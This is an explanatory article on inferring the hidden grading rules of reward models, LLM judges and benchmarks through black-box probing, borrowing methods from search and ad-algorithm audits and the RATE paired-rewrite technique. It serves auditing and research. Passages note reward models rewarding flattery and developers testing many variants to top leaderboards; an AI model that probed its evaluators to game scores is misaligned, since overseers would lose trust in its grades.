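# Reconstructing the hidden grading rules of AI evaluators by black-box probing

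## What are AI evaluators, and what do they hide?

An AI evaluator is an automated system that grades the output of other AI systems. Developers use evaluators to train chatbots, choose between versions of a product and rank models, mostly because human graders are too slow and expensive for the amount of text involved. There are three main kinds. A reward model is a neural network trained to take a prompt and a response and output a single number. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the sort of system behind ChatGPT, instructed to score, compare or rank responses. A benchmark is a set of tasks and a procedure for turning a system's answers into a score.

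Owners often keep part of an evaluator secret, and a reward model may have no written rule at all. The grading rule is whatever actually determines the evaluator's outputs. An outsider who wants to find it usually has only black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and see outputs. A query is one input together with the output the evaluator returns for it.

### Reward models

OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used human preferences to train a summarising model. The researchers trained an initial model and asked people to choose the better of two summaries of the same long Reddit post, repeating this for many posts. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then fine-tuned the summariser to earn high rewards through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. Chatbot developers adopted the same method under the name reinforcement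 learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The people who make the comparisons never hand out a number. They only say which response won. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, explain that the numbers typically come from the Bradley-Terry formula, a statistical model of paired contests that works much like a chess rating:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

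Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one summary scores 2.0 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and $\sigma(1.5)$ is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that 82 people in 100 would pick the higher-scoring summary. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to reduce a penalty across the whole set of comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. In this example it is 0.20 if the person chose the higher-scoring summary and 1.70 if they chose the other.

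The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, and a reward has meaning only relative to the reward for another response to the same prompt. Christian and colleagues had ten publicly available reward models score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one with 2 billion parameters, "LOVE" scored 4.562, "miracle" 3.859 and "Killers" −9.312. By the formula, people would choose "LOVE" over "miracle" about 67 percent of the time. Taken literally, the formula also predicts that they would choose "Killers" over "LOVE" about once in a million comparisons, which is too rare for any realistic collection of human comparisons to check.

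Some newer reward models write out their reasoning before they score a response. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a "generative" reward model that reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then scores each one for helpfulness and ranks them. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), another NVIDIA report, several research groups have found that such models generalise better than traditional Bradley-Terry reward models. Generative reward models are very similar to LLM judges. The main difference is that the developer has trained the model specifically to grade, rather than just instructing it to.

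The reward model's score may also be only part of the grade. When training Nemotron-Cascade 2, NVIDIA's researchers adjusted the rewards for length and added a bonus for concise answers of sufficient quality. A perfect copy of the reward model would not include that part of the grading rule.

The owner may not know the rule either. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that "we often don't deeply understand what the RM is actually rewarding". They explain that the training data are large, noisy and mixed, so a reward model can learn to reward flattery or surface style even though nobody intended it to.

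### LLM judges

A teacher can set up an LLM judge by pasting a pupil's algebra solution into a chatbot, along with the correct answer and a marking scheme, and asking for a mark out of ten. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) studies this kind of task, where the judge has to notice missing steps and decide on partial credit. The marking scheme is the rubric, which is the set of written criteria an evaluator is told to apply.

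Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a judge as a function

$$R = P_\theta(X_n, C)$$

where $X_n$ is the set of $n$ items to grade, $C$ is the context (instructions, rubric, worked examples), $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the language model, and $R$ is the result. With one item the grading is pointwise and gives an absolute mark, as for the algebra solution. With two it is pairwise: which of these cover letters is better? With more than two it is listwise, and the judge puts, say, five cover letters in order. $R$ can be a score, a label, a preference or a ranking, and some judges add a written reason.

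Rubrics can also divide a grade into separate criteria, with the judge answering yes or no to each. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a growing practice, in which every task can have its own list of criteria. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt for such checks in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The prompt gives the judge the task, one rubric item and the submitted work, and its instructions end with "Do not award partial credit."

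Someone who has the rubric may still not have the whole grading rule. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges tend to favour score options at particular positions in the rubric's list, and that the size of this bias differs from model to model. Such a preference can affect the grade even though no rubric states it. The formula above points to the same conclusion, because the rubric is only one part of $C$, and the grade also depends on $\theta$. An outsider may therefore be missing the rubric, the rest of the prompt, the identity of the language model, or the code that turns its text into a final mark.

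### Benchmarks

For the SAT, the American college admission test, the College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications of what the test measures. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues use the SAT as a model for AI testing. They divide a benchmark's content into questions, answer keys, a decision rule for matching answers to keys, and a procedure for combining the results into one number. An owner can hide each of these separately.

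- Hidden questions: Scale AI, a company that sells training data, ranks models on its SEAL leaderboards with unpublished test sets. The usual reason is contamination, meaning that test questions leak into training data. Truong and colleagues cite the case of GPT-4, which solved 10 out of 10 older programming problems from the site Codeforces and 0 out of 10 recent ones.
- Hidden answers: a tester can have the questions without the key. For CritPt, a set of 70 problems, Artificial Analysis submits models' answers to an official grading server.
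- Hidden scoring instructions: AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines a secret set of prompts with a private evaluator, as MLCommons' *Technical Users* page explains. A developer who somehow obtained the prompts would still not know what counts as a safe answer.
- Hidden weights: an owner can publish the separate results and the combined index but not how much each result counts. Truong and colleagues point to work in economics by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which uncertainty about the weights makes the people under assessment spread their effort over several measures.

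Artificial Analysis publishes the weights of all nine evaluations in version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which are grouped into four categories worth 25 percent each. It also publishes the conversion for AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that counts for 15 percent of the index. The test produces an Elo rating, a chess-style score computed from head-to-head comparisons and rubric results. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a model rated 1,000 gets a quarter of the available credit, or 3.75 percentage points of the index. But it keeps some tasks private, including the 657 from AutomationBench, a test of office automation.

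Evaluations can also hide information from both sides. Google DeepMind (2026) describes "double-blind" evaluations, run inside a secured computing environment, in which the model's owner cannot see the test prompts and the tester cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

### What an outsider can see

NVIDIA had already put the weights of *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* online when Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major industry or nonprofit lab had openly released a reward model. NVIDIA also released a 70-billion-parameter reward model that its researchers had used to train one of the company's chat models. OpenAI's code release for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) included code to run the trained reward model. In March 2026, NVIDIA released a generative reward model alongside *Nemotron 3 Super*. The released files listed in *Nemotron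 3 Ultra* (2026) include one labelled "GenRM used for RLHF", meaning the grader that helped train the published model.

The 2025 statement still seems roughly right for the companies behind the best-known chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) covers what eight large developers had opened to outside safety researchers. It lists model weights and, at Anthropic, employee-level access for one researcher, but no reward models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have released, or to sell access to, the reward models behind their current products. Cloud customers can instead buy tools to build their own graders. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026) advertises a service in which the customer defines the reward, with fixed rules or with an AI judge.

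So academic work on reward models relies heavily on stand-ins for the big labs' private graders. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists ten reward models from small developers such as Skywork and RLHFlow, who built them on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. It is uncertain how far results from these models apply to the private graders, and Christian and colleagues found large differences even between reward models with similar training.

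| Evaluator | What an outsider can send | What comes back | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with public weights | Any prompt and response, as often as computing power allows | A number, sometimes with written reasoning | Nothing in the file, but it contains no readable rule |
| A lab's private reward model | Nothing | Only the product trained with it | Scores, weights and training comparisons |
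| LLM judge behind a service | One or more responses | A score, verdict or ranking, sometimes with a reason | Often the rubric, the rest of the prompt and the underlying model |
| Benchmark with a private scorer | A whole AI system, or a file of answers | Usually an aggregate score | Questions, answer key or scoring instructions |
| Public leaderboard that takes no submissions | Nothing | A ranking and combined scores | Possibly the weights as well as the test |

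The private reward model is the hardest case, because the outsider has to infer the grader from the behaviour of the chatbot it helped to train. With benchmarks, a single query can be very large. If the owner returns only a total score, the outsider may have to run a model through thousands of questions to learn one number.

### Who wants to know

A reward model gives researchers a fairly direct record of the values a developer trains into a chatbot. Christian and colleagues found that open reward models systematically gave lower scores to references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. Any chatbot trained on those scores could pick up the same bias.

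Developers whose models get ranked have a commercial motive to learn how the grading works. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 and published only the strongest, according to Truong and colleagues. Customers and investors have an interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) notes that evaluations inform product and investment decisions, while private data companies increasingly run them with hidden prompts. Scale AI both sells training data to model developers and ranks models, which is a reason to want an independent check. Regulators that penalised companies for a poor safety grade would need to know what earns one.

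### Four levels of reconstruction

"Working out the grading rule" can mean several things. Suppose an LLM judge scores customer-service replies from 1 to 10, and an outsider suspects it scores long ones higher.

- Detecting a dependence means showing that an attribute, some feature of the response such as length or tone, affects the grade at all. The outsider pads replies without changing their substance, and the marks move by more than chance would explain.
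- Measuring the dependence means putting a size on it, for example that 100 extra words add 0.6 points on average to replies of this type.
- Predicting grades means anticipating the judge on replies that played no part in the investigation. The usual tool is a surrogate, a model trained on the evaluator's outputs. Its agreement is the share of fresh cases on which it gives the same verdict as the evaluator.
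- Stating the rule means writing down what determines the grade in a form that a person can read and apply: six points for a correct answer, up to four for courtesy, minus two for anything under 50 words.

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. If correctness nearly always decides which of two replies wins, the length effect could be real and precisely measured but useless for predicting the winner. A surrogate could match the judge 95 times in 100 and be just as opaque, while a readable rule can leave a lot out. Sodhi and colleagues searched for written rubrics that would make an LLM judge imitate one of OpenAI's reward models. For one group of users, the judge using these rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76 percent of new pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Even full agreement would not quite settle what the rule is, because different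 rules can produce the same grades.

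## How have researchers audited search and advertising algorithms?

The methods for testing a hidden rule from outside come largely from research on racial discrimination. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect discrimination in housing. Researchers present a decision-maker with applicants who match on everything relevant except one attribute, and compare the responses. To study hiring, they might write two equivalent résumés, put the name Emily on one and Lakisha on the other, and toss a coin to decide which résumé each employer receives, so that the two groups of employers don't differ systematically. If the Emily résumés then get more interviews than chance would explain, the name caused the difference.

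Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed auditing internet platforms in the same way. They begin with SABRE, American Airlines' flight reservation system. The airline's staff noticed that travel agents tended to book whichever flight came first on the screen, and they adjusted the display to favour American's flights. In 1984 US regulators ordered reservation systems to tell anyone who asked which criteria they used to rank flights and how each was weighted. Search and social media companies now treat their ranking algorithms as trade secrets, so researchers have mostly had to study them by experiment.

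### Five audit designs

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs, which differ in what the researcher can see and control.

- Code audit: the researcher reads the algorithm itself. This can show which inputs the program uses, but its behaviour also depends on the data that pass through it. Expert programmers who read Reddit's published ranking code disagreed in public about what it did.
- User survey: the researcher asks people what a platform showed them, or collects their searches and results. The experiences are real, but people misremember. Without random assignment, it is also hard to say why one group got worse results than another.
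- Scraping audit: a program sends a platform many requests and records the replies. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this method to count 76,897 film micro-genres on Netflix. It is good for mapping what a system contains and weak on causes, again because nothing is random.
- Sock-puppet audit: software poses as users and records what the system shows them. The researcher decides what each fake user looks like and can assign attributes at random, so this design can establish causes. The fake users may not behave like real ones, and platforms' terms usually forbid them.
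- Crowdsourced audit: paid workers or volunteers take the place of the software. Sandvig and colleagues considered this the most promising design, partly because they expected it to cause less legal trouble. It costs more, and the testers bring their own histories with them unless they use fresh accounts.

Researchers seldom get to inspect an algorithm's source code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one study had done so. Bekavac and Mayer examined the roughly 615,000 lines of code that X, formerly Twitter, has published for its recommendation system. They started from the timeline a user sees and traced each decision back to whatever produced it. In 13 places they could trace no further because the program relies on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. For example, the published code multiplies the score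 of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, but the live system may use a different factor. The code also attaches labels from Grok, X's language model, to each post, but the prompts and weights behind those labels are missing. The code therefore shows the form of some parts of the formula but not the numbers, and researchers would still need experiments to find out how much each part matters.

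### Search engines and the problem of noise

Two people who enter the same search at the same moment can get different results for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists several. The search engine constantly updates its index, its data centres can be slightly out of sync, and the company tests alternative rankings on some users. An earlier search can also affect the results of a later one. When the researchers searched Google for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters", the second set of results included branches in Hawaii. The effect wore off after ten minutes, so they left 11 minutes between searches.

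The researchers controlled for noise mainly by duplicating an account. To test whether gender affected results, they created four accounts: one male, one female, one "other", and a second female account identical to the first. All four ran the same 120 searches at the same time, every day for 30 days. Any difference between the two female accounts had to be noise, so the researchers counted the male account's results as personalised only if they differed from the female account's by more than that.

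In a pilot experiment, two identically configured browsers received almost exactly the same links from Google. The average Jaccard index (the number of links on both pages divided by the number on either) was 0.998. The order of the links varied more. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and falls as pairs of items swap places, averaged 0.88. On a page of ten results, which contains 45 pairs, this means that about three pairs were in opposite order. If an auditor found three swapped pairs between a male and a female account, the difference would therefore be indistinguishable from noise.

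Hannák and colleagues recruited 200 Google users and 100 Bing users. Whenever a participant's browser ran a search, the researchers ran the same search from two fresh control accounts. After subtracting the differences between the controls, they attributed 11.7 percent of Google results and 15.8 percent of Bing results to personalisation. They also used artificial accounts to test which user attributes were responsible. Only being logged in and the location of the user's IP address had a measurable effect; age, gender and browsing history made no difference above the noise. These experiments date from 2012 and 2013, so they are weak evidence about Google today, but duplicate accounts are still a good way to separate personalisation from noise.

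In *Scaling up Search Engine Audits*, Ulloa, Makhortykh and Urman (2021) applied the method on a larger scale, using up to 720 agents in 15 data collections. The agents were automated browsers that typed searches, scrolled and saved every page. They all started a new round of searches together every seven minutes, and deleted their cookies and history after each round. Because many agents did exactly the same thing at the same time, the differences between their results measure the noise directly and cannot be explained by timing.

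Some agents returned no data. The Russian search engine Yandex blocked many with captchas, and Google detected agents using the Chrome browser more often than those using Firefox. In one round in October 2020, 30 percent of the Chrome agents assigned to Google's main search returned results, compared with 99 percent of the Firefox agents. These losses could bias a comparison between the two browsers, because the agents that returned results may not be typical.

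Political researchers have since used the approach to study elections. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025) used agents to search for the names of all 5,883 candidates in Switzerland's 2023 federal elections. Several agents ran at the same time to separate changes over time from random variation.

### AdFisher: a thousand browsers looking for work

Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, ran sock-puppet audits of Google's advertising with their tool AdFisher. Google's Ad Settings page let users see and edit some of what the company had inferred about them, including their gender. The researchers tested whether changing the gender setting changed the ads.

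AdFisher opened browsers with no history, ten at a time, the most the team's equipment could run. It randomly set the gender to female in half of them and male in the other half. Each browser visited the 100 most popular employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* website. The researchers ran 100 blocks of ten, or 1,000 browsers, over 45 hours in May 2014.

The researchers trained a machine-learning program on the ads from 900 browsers, without deciding in advance which ads to compare. The program learned to guess a browser's gender setting from the ads it had received. When tested on the other 100 browsers, it was right 93 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if gender had no effect.

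The researchers used a permutation test to check whether the program's result could be due to luck. They randomly shuffled the gender labels a million times and counted how often the program did at least as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. They shuffled labels only within a block, so that each browser was compared with others running at the same time. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if gender made no difference, was below 0.00005 even after a correction for running five gender experiments.

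The ads that best identified the male browsers were for a career-coaching service offering "$200k+" jobs. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. People often remember AdFisher for this finding, but it was the only significant result among the five gender experiments. When the researchers repeated the experiment in July, the program classified browsers correctly only 55 percent of the time, which is consistent with chance. The coaching ads had dropped from 2,170 appearances to 48, all to male browsers, which was too few to establish a difference. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of an effect in May 2014, caused mostly by one advertiser's ads. Datta and colleagues could not tell whether Google or the advertisers were responsible.

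Another AdFisher result replicated better but is harder to interpret. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, while the control browsers received none. The pattern reappeared in July and on the *Guardian*'s website. However, Watershed's own site was one of the 100 sites the browsers had visited, so the researchers could not separate the effect of an interest in substance abuse from the effect of visiting that site. Google may have been showing the ads to anyone who had visited it, a common practice called remarketing, without inferring anything about addiction.

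### Paired job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn

An auditor who buys the ads can rule out the advertiser as the cause of a skewed audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann did this on Facebook and LinkedIn in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021). Earlier researchers had found that Facebook delivered ads for jobs such as lumberjack to audiences skewed by gender, even when the advertiser targeted men and women equally. Facebook could answer that more of the men were qualified, and US law lets job advertisers consider genuine occupational qualifications. Imana and colleagues therefore needed a test in which qualifications could not explain the skew.

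The researchers looked for pairs of real vacancies with similar requirements but very different gender ratios in their workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98 percent of drivers were male, and at Instacart, where more than half were female. They ran both ads at the same time, to the same roughly gender-balanced audience, with neutral text and images. If more men were online that day, or other advertisers were bidding heavily to reach women, both ads would be affected equally. Differences in qualifications would also affect both ads about equally, since anyone qualified for one job was about equally qualified for the other. If the Instacart ad still reached a larger share of women, the platform was probably reproducing the existing difference between the workforces.

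LinkedIn did not report the gender of the people who saw an ad, only their county. The researchers got around this with voter records from North Carolina. They uploaded only men from half of the state's counties and only women from the other half, so that a viewer's county revealed their gender, although inferring gender introduces errors of its own. To compare two ads they used a Z-test:

$$Z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

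Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people who saw each ad, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of women among them, and $\hat{s}$ is the share of women in both groups combined. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a significant skew.

In one LinkedIn run, the Domino's ad reached 241 men and 233 women whose county was known (49.2 percent women), and the Instacart ad reached 194 men and 232 women (54.5 percent women). The difference is not significant, with a Z of about 1.6 in absolute value. The same gap would have been significant with about 700 people per ad instead of about 450, so the run does not rule out a skew of a few percentage points on LinkedIn.

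The researchers also compared software engineering jobs at Netflix and Nvidia, and sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealership, and ran each of the three pairs on three different audiences. Facebook's delivery was significantly skewed in all nine trials, and LinkedIn's in one, where the skew was only just significant. Because the same test gave such different results on the two platforms, the method itself is less likely to have produced the skew.

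One possible explanation is that women were more likely to click on an Instacart ad and Facebook's algorithm had learned this. Imana and colleagues would still hold the platform responsible, because being likely to click on a job ad doesn't make someone qualified for the job. To test part of this explanation, they changed the objective they gave Facebook from finding people likely to act on the ad to reaching as many people as possible. The gap shrank for all three job pairs but was still statistically significant in at least two of the three runs for each pair. The advertiser's choice of objective may therefore account for some of the skew, but apparently not all of it.

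### When the average effect is zero

Scripted browsers imitate people poorly, which is a problem for auditing social media feeds because a feed reacts to everything its user does. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, had an LLM control 1,120 accounts on X. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and the LLM decided in character whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Accounts with the same persona had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly changed the age, gender or location displayed on some of their profiles. A 55-year-old and a 25-year-old normally differ in both their displayed age and what they click on, and this design separates the effects of the two.

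The accounts saw more than 200,000 posts in the 24 days after the US election of November 2024. Averaged over all personas, changing the profile mostly had no detectable effect on how toxic or political the feed was. Within individual personas, though, significant effects were about twice as common as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. If showing an older age brings one kind of user more political posts and another kind fewer, the average can be zero even though the algorithm uses age. The evidence about any particular persona is weaker, because at that rate roughly half of the significant effects could be flukes.

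### Effects without a formula

These audits mostly established that an attribute changed the outcome. Some also measured by how much, but none recovered the ranking formula. AdFisher's program accurately predicted a user's profile from the ads, but it could not have predicted which ads a new user would get. It could therefore detect a dependence, but it was not a surrogate for Google's algorithm. Imana and colleagues showed that Facebook's ad delivery depended on something related to gender, but did not identify what the algorithm had computed.

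Search engines' ranking rules remain largely hidden after more than a decade of audits. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, found that both Google and Bing tended to favour left-leaning media before the 2024 US election, but they write that it remains unclear which factors determine individual search results and how much each one counts. A leak of internal Google documents in 2024 gave outsiders a rare chance to compare their guesses with the company's own descriptions.

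For many purposes, auditors only need to measure an algorithm's effects and don't have to work out its formula. In 2022 Meta settled allegations of discriminatory advertising with the US Department of Justice and changed how it delivered housing ads. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports a test of the new system with real ads, which the researchers ran without knowing Meta's formula. They found that the differences between groups shrank, but advertisers paid more for each person they reached.

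### What carries over to AI evaluators

Most of these experimental methods work for AI evaluators with little change. In the earlier example of a judge suspected of favouring long replies, the auditor can choose at random which replies to pad. A paired edit is better still, because it compares two versions of the same reply that are meant to differ in only one attribute, like Emily and Lakisha's résumés. The auditor should also submit some replies twice, which is the counterpart of the duplicate account. If a judge gives the same reply a 7 and then an 8, a one-point difference between two versions means little. Repeats matter less for a reward model with public weights, which normally gives the same input practically the same score every time.

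The results from X suggest checking each type of prompt separately. A judge could reward length in essays but penalize it in answers to factual questions, and an auditor who looked only at the average might conclude that length has no effect.

In other ways, auditing an evaluator is much easier. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 on their experiments, and Hannák and colleagues had to wait 11 minutes between searches. Morosini and colleagues point out that someone auditing a personalised feed cannot rerun the algorithm with one input changed, because each account's history depends on what the platform has already shown it. An evaluator usually keeps no such history. If the owner allows queries, an auditor can usually send two versions of each of thousands of replies to the same judge, without creating fake users.

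The difficult part is making two versions of a text that differ in only one way. AdFisher could change a user's gender setting with one click and leave everything else alone, but text has no such settings. Adding 100 words to a customer-service reply also adds information or repetition, and making the reply more polite usually makes it longer. If the grade goes up, any of these changes could be the reason, just as the visit to Watershed's website could explain the rehabilitation ads. Paired edits can therefore resemble the older audits that sent actors to apply for jobs in person, where, as Sandvig and colleagues note, two testers always differ in more ways than the one under study.

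Imana and colleagues faced a similar problem, since Domino's and Instacart differ in much more than the gender of their drivers. They dealt with it partly by repeating the test with companies that differed in other ways. An auditor can likewise lengthen replies with examples in one test, restatements in another and background information in a third. If the grade rises every time, length becomes a more plausible explanation than any one kind of added material.

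## Can paired edits show what a reward model rewards?

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can mislead an auditor about whether a reward model favours length, no matter how many answers are included. People who write long answers may also know more about the subject, spell better or use headings, so the difference in scores may reflect these attributes as well as length, a problem statisticians call confounding. Confounding can also hide an effect. If the long answers in the collection tend to ramble, a reward model that does favour length could still give long and short answers similar average scores.

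What the auditor needs to know is how the score of the same answer would change if only its length changed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, express this as an average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt, $Y(1)$ is a response with the attribute, $Y(0)$ is the same response without it, $R$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all prompts and responses. The two versions must match in everything else, including topic, tone and spelling. If the long versions of three answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 higher than the short versions, the average effect of length on those answers is 0.3.

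An auditor can also average the change in score over only the responses that already have the attribute, or only those that lack it. The two averages can differ, since making curt replies polite might raise the score more than making polite replies curt would lower it.

A dataset normally contains only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. Language models can do this cheaply, but they usually change more than they are told to.

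### Rewriting twice

The method that Reber and colleagues propose, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), accepts that the rewrites will be imperfect and tries to make their flaws cancel. For length, it works like this:

1. Label each response as long or short.
2. Ask a language model to make the long ones short and the short ones long, and to change nothing else.
3. Ask it to reverse the change, so that each response has its original length again.
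4. Have the reward model score both rewrites, and subtract the short version's score from the long version's. The original response plays no part in this comparison.
5. Average the differences.

The extra rewrite controls for side effects of rewriting. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, which nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to do. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore include the effect of better spelling. Comparing the two rewrites avoids this because both have good spelling.

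The researchers demonstrated this with an attribute that should not matter at all: whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos to 30 percent of the words in reviews that did, so one began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some" and corrected the typos. When asked to reverse the change, it wrote "It was great to see some", with the typos still corrected. Another review began with "My girlfriend" and had no added typos. The reward model gave these scores:

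| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a vowel, many typos | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant, typos gone) | −5.6 (vowel, typos gone) |
| Begins with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Comparing the two originals suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. By the Bradley-Terry formula, people would then choose the review with the initial consonant about 92 percent of the time. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, or −1.0 on average. Comparing each review's two rewrites gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, which is close to the expected effect of zero.

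### When the side effects cancel

Suppose the score is the sum of two parts: $a$, which depends on the attribute and on everything the rewriter leaves alone, and $b$, which depends on side effects such as corrected spelling. The difference between the two rewrites is then

$$\big[a(1) + b(\xi_1)\big] - \big[a(0) + b(\xi_0)\big]$$

where $\xi_1$ and $\xi_0$ are the side effects in the versions with and without the attribute. If the same kinds of side effect are equally likely in both versions, the $b$ terms cancel on average and leave $a(1) - a(0)$, the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that under these conditions the estimate is right on average, and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. Four times as many responses would halve the typical error.

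The argument depends on two assumptions. One is that a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions. This can fail when changing the attribute also changes what the answer says. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o made a positive answer about a criminal justice degree negative by changing what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do. The answer's score from the reward model ArmoRM fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. The double rewrite gives an effect of 0.070, almost the same as the 0.068 from a single rewrite. Much of this effect could be a penalty for no longer answering the question, but it would count as an effect of sentiment under both methods.

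The other assumption is that side effects add the same amount to the score whether or not the response has the attribute. A reward model might give long answers an extra point if they contain typos but only 0.2 points if they don't. Neither rewrite would contain typos, so RATE would report 0.2, even if most of the original answers did. In such cases RATE measures the effect of length in GPT-4o's prose, which may not be the prose the auditor cares about.

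Some attributes also don't apply to some responses. When GPT-4o had to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it ended up with a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues looked for such cases by reading samples, and they acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite is subjective.

### Tests with a known answer

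To check the method, Reber and colleagues repeated the vowel experiment with different amounts of misspelling. As misspelling increased, comparing averages and using a single rewrite both showed a growing penalty for initial vowels, while the penalty estimated with the double rewrite stayed near zero.

Another test used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. This small network was trained to recognise positive reviews and should largely ignore length. The test used 11 collections of about 9,000 film reviews each. In the first, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, every positive review was long and every negative one short. Across the collections, the comparison of averages showed a growing effect of length that was really due to sentiment. The single-rewrite estimates were near zero but drifted downwards, while the double-rewrite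 estimates stayed near zero.

The third test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. The true effect of helpfulness on the score was unknown, but it should not depend on how often helpful responses in the collection are also complex. When the researchers varied this overlap, the estimate from comparing averages changed a lot, and the estimate from the double rewrite changed much less.

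These results are good evidence that RATE removes confounding already in the data. They are weaker evidence that it removes every side effect of rewriting, because GPT-4o corrects typos in both rewriting directions, and RATE handles that kind of side effect best.

The choice of method also matters for real reward models. Comparing averages gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and a smaller effect for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mostly an artefact of comparing averages. The rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

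RATE needs only the evaluator's outputs, so it also works on closed systems. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used the same procedure on four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025). They wrote 100 pairs for each of five attributes and also asked people to choose between the two versions in each pair. The evaluators favoured the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time but the wordier version only 60.1 percent of the time, which fits a real but modest effect of length.

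A paired edit on its own can show that lists raise a reward model's score, but not whether they should. The human choices help to answer that. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in only about 15 percent of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked the lists too. They differed in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

### Paraphrases, opposite edits and templates

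A paired edit can also change an outcome simply because the evaluator is sensitive to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after a comparison with paraphrases.

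This problem is worst for measures that count every change, because random changes in opposite directions add up instead of tending to cancel, as they do in an average of score differences. Yang and colleagues did find a clear gender bias when they measured the direction of the changes in another task, which was to guess people's occupations from their biographies. An auditor who counts how often a reward model reverses its ranking should therefore also count the reversals after a harmless paraphrase.

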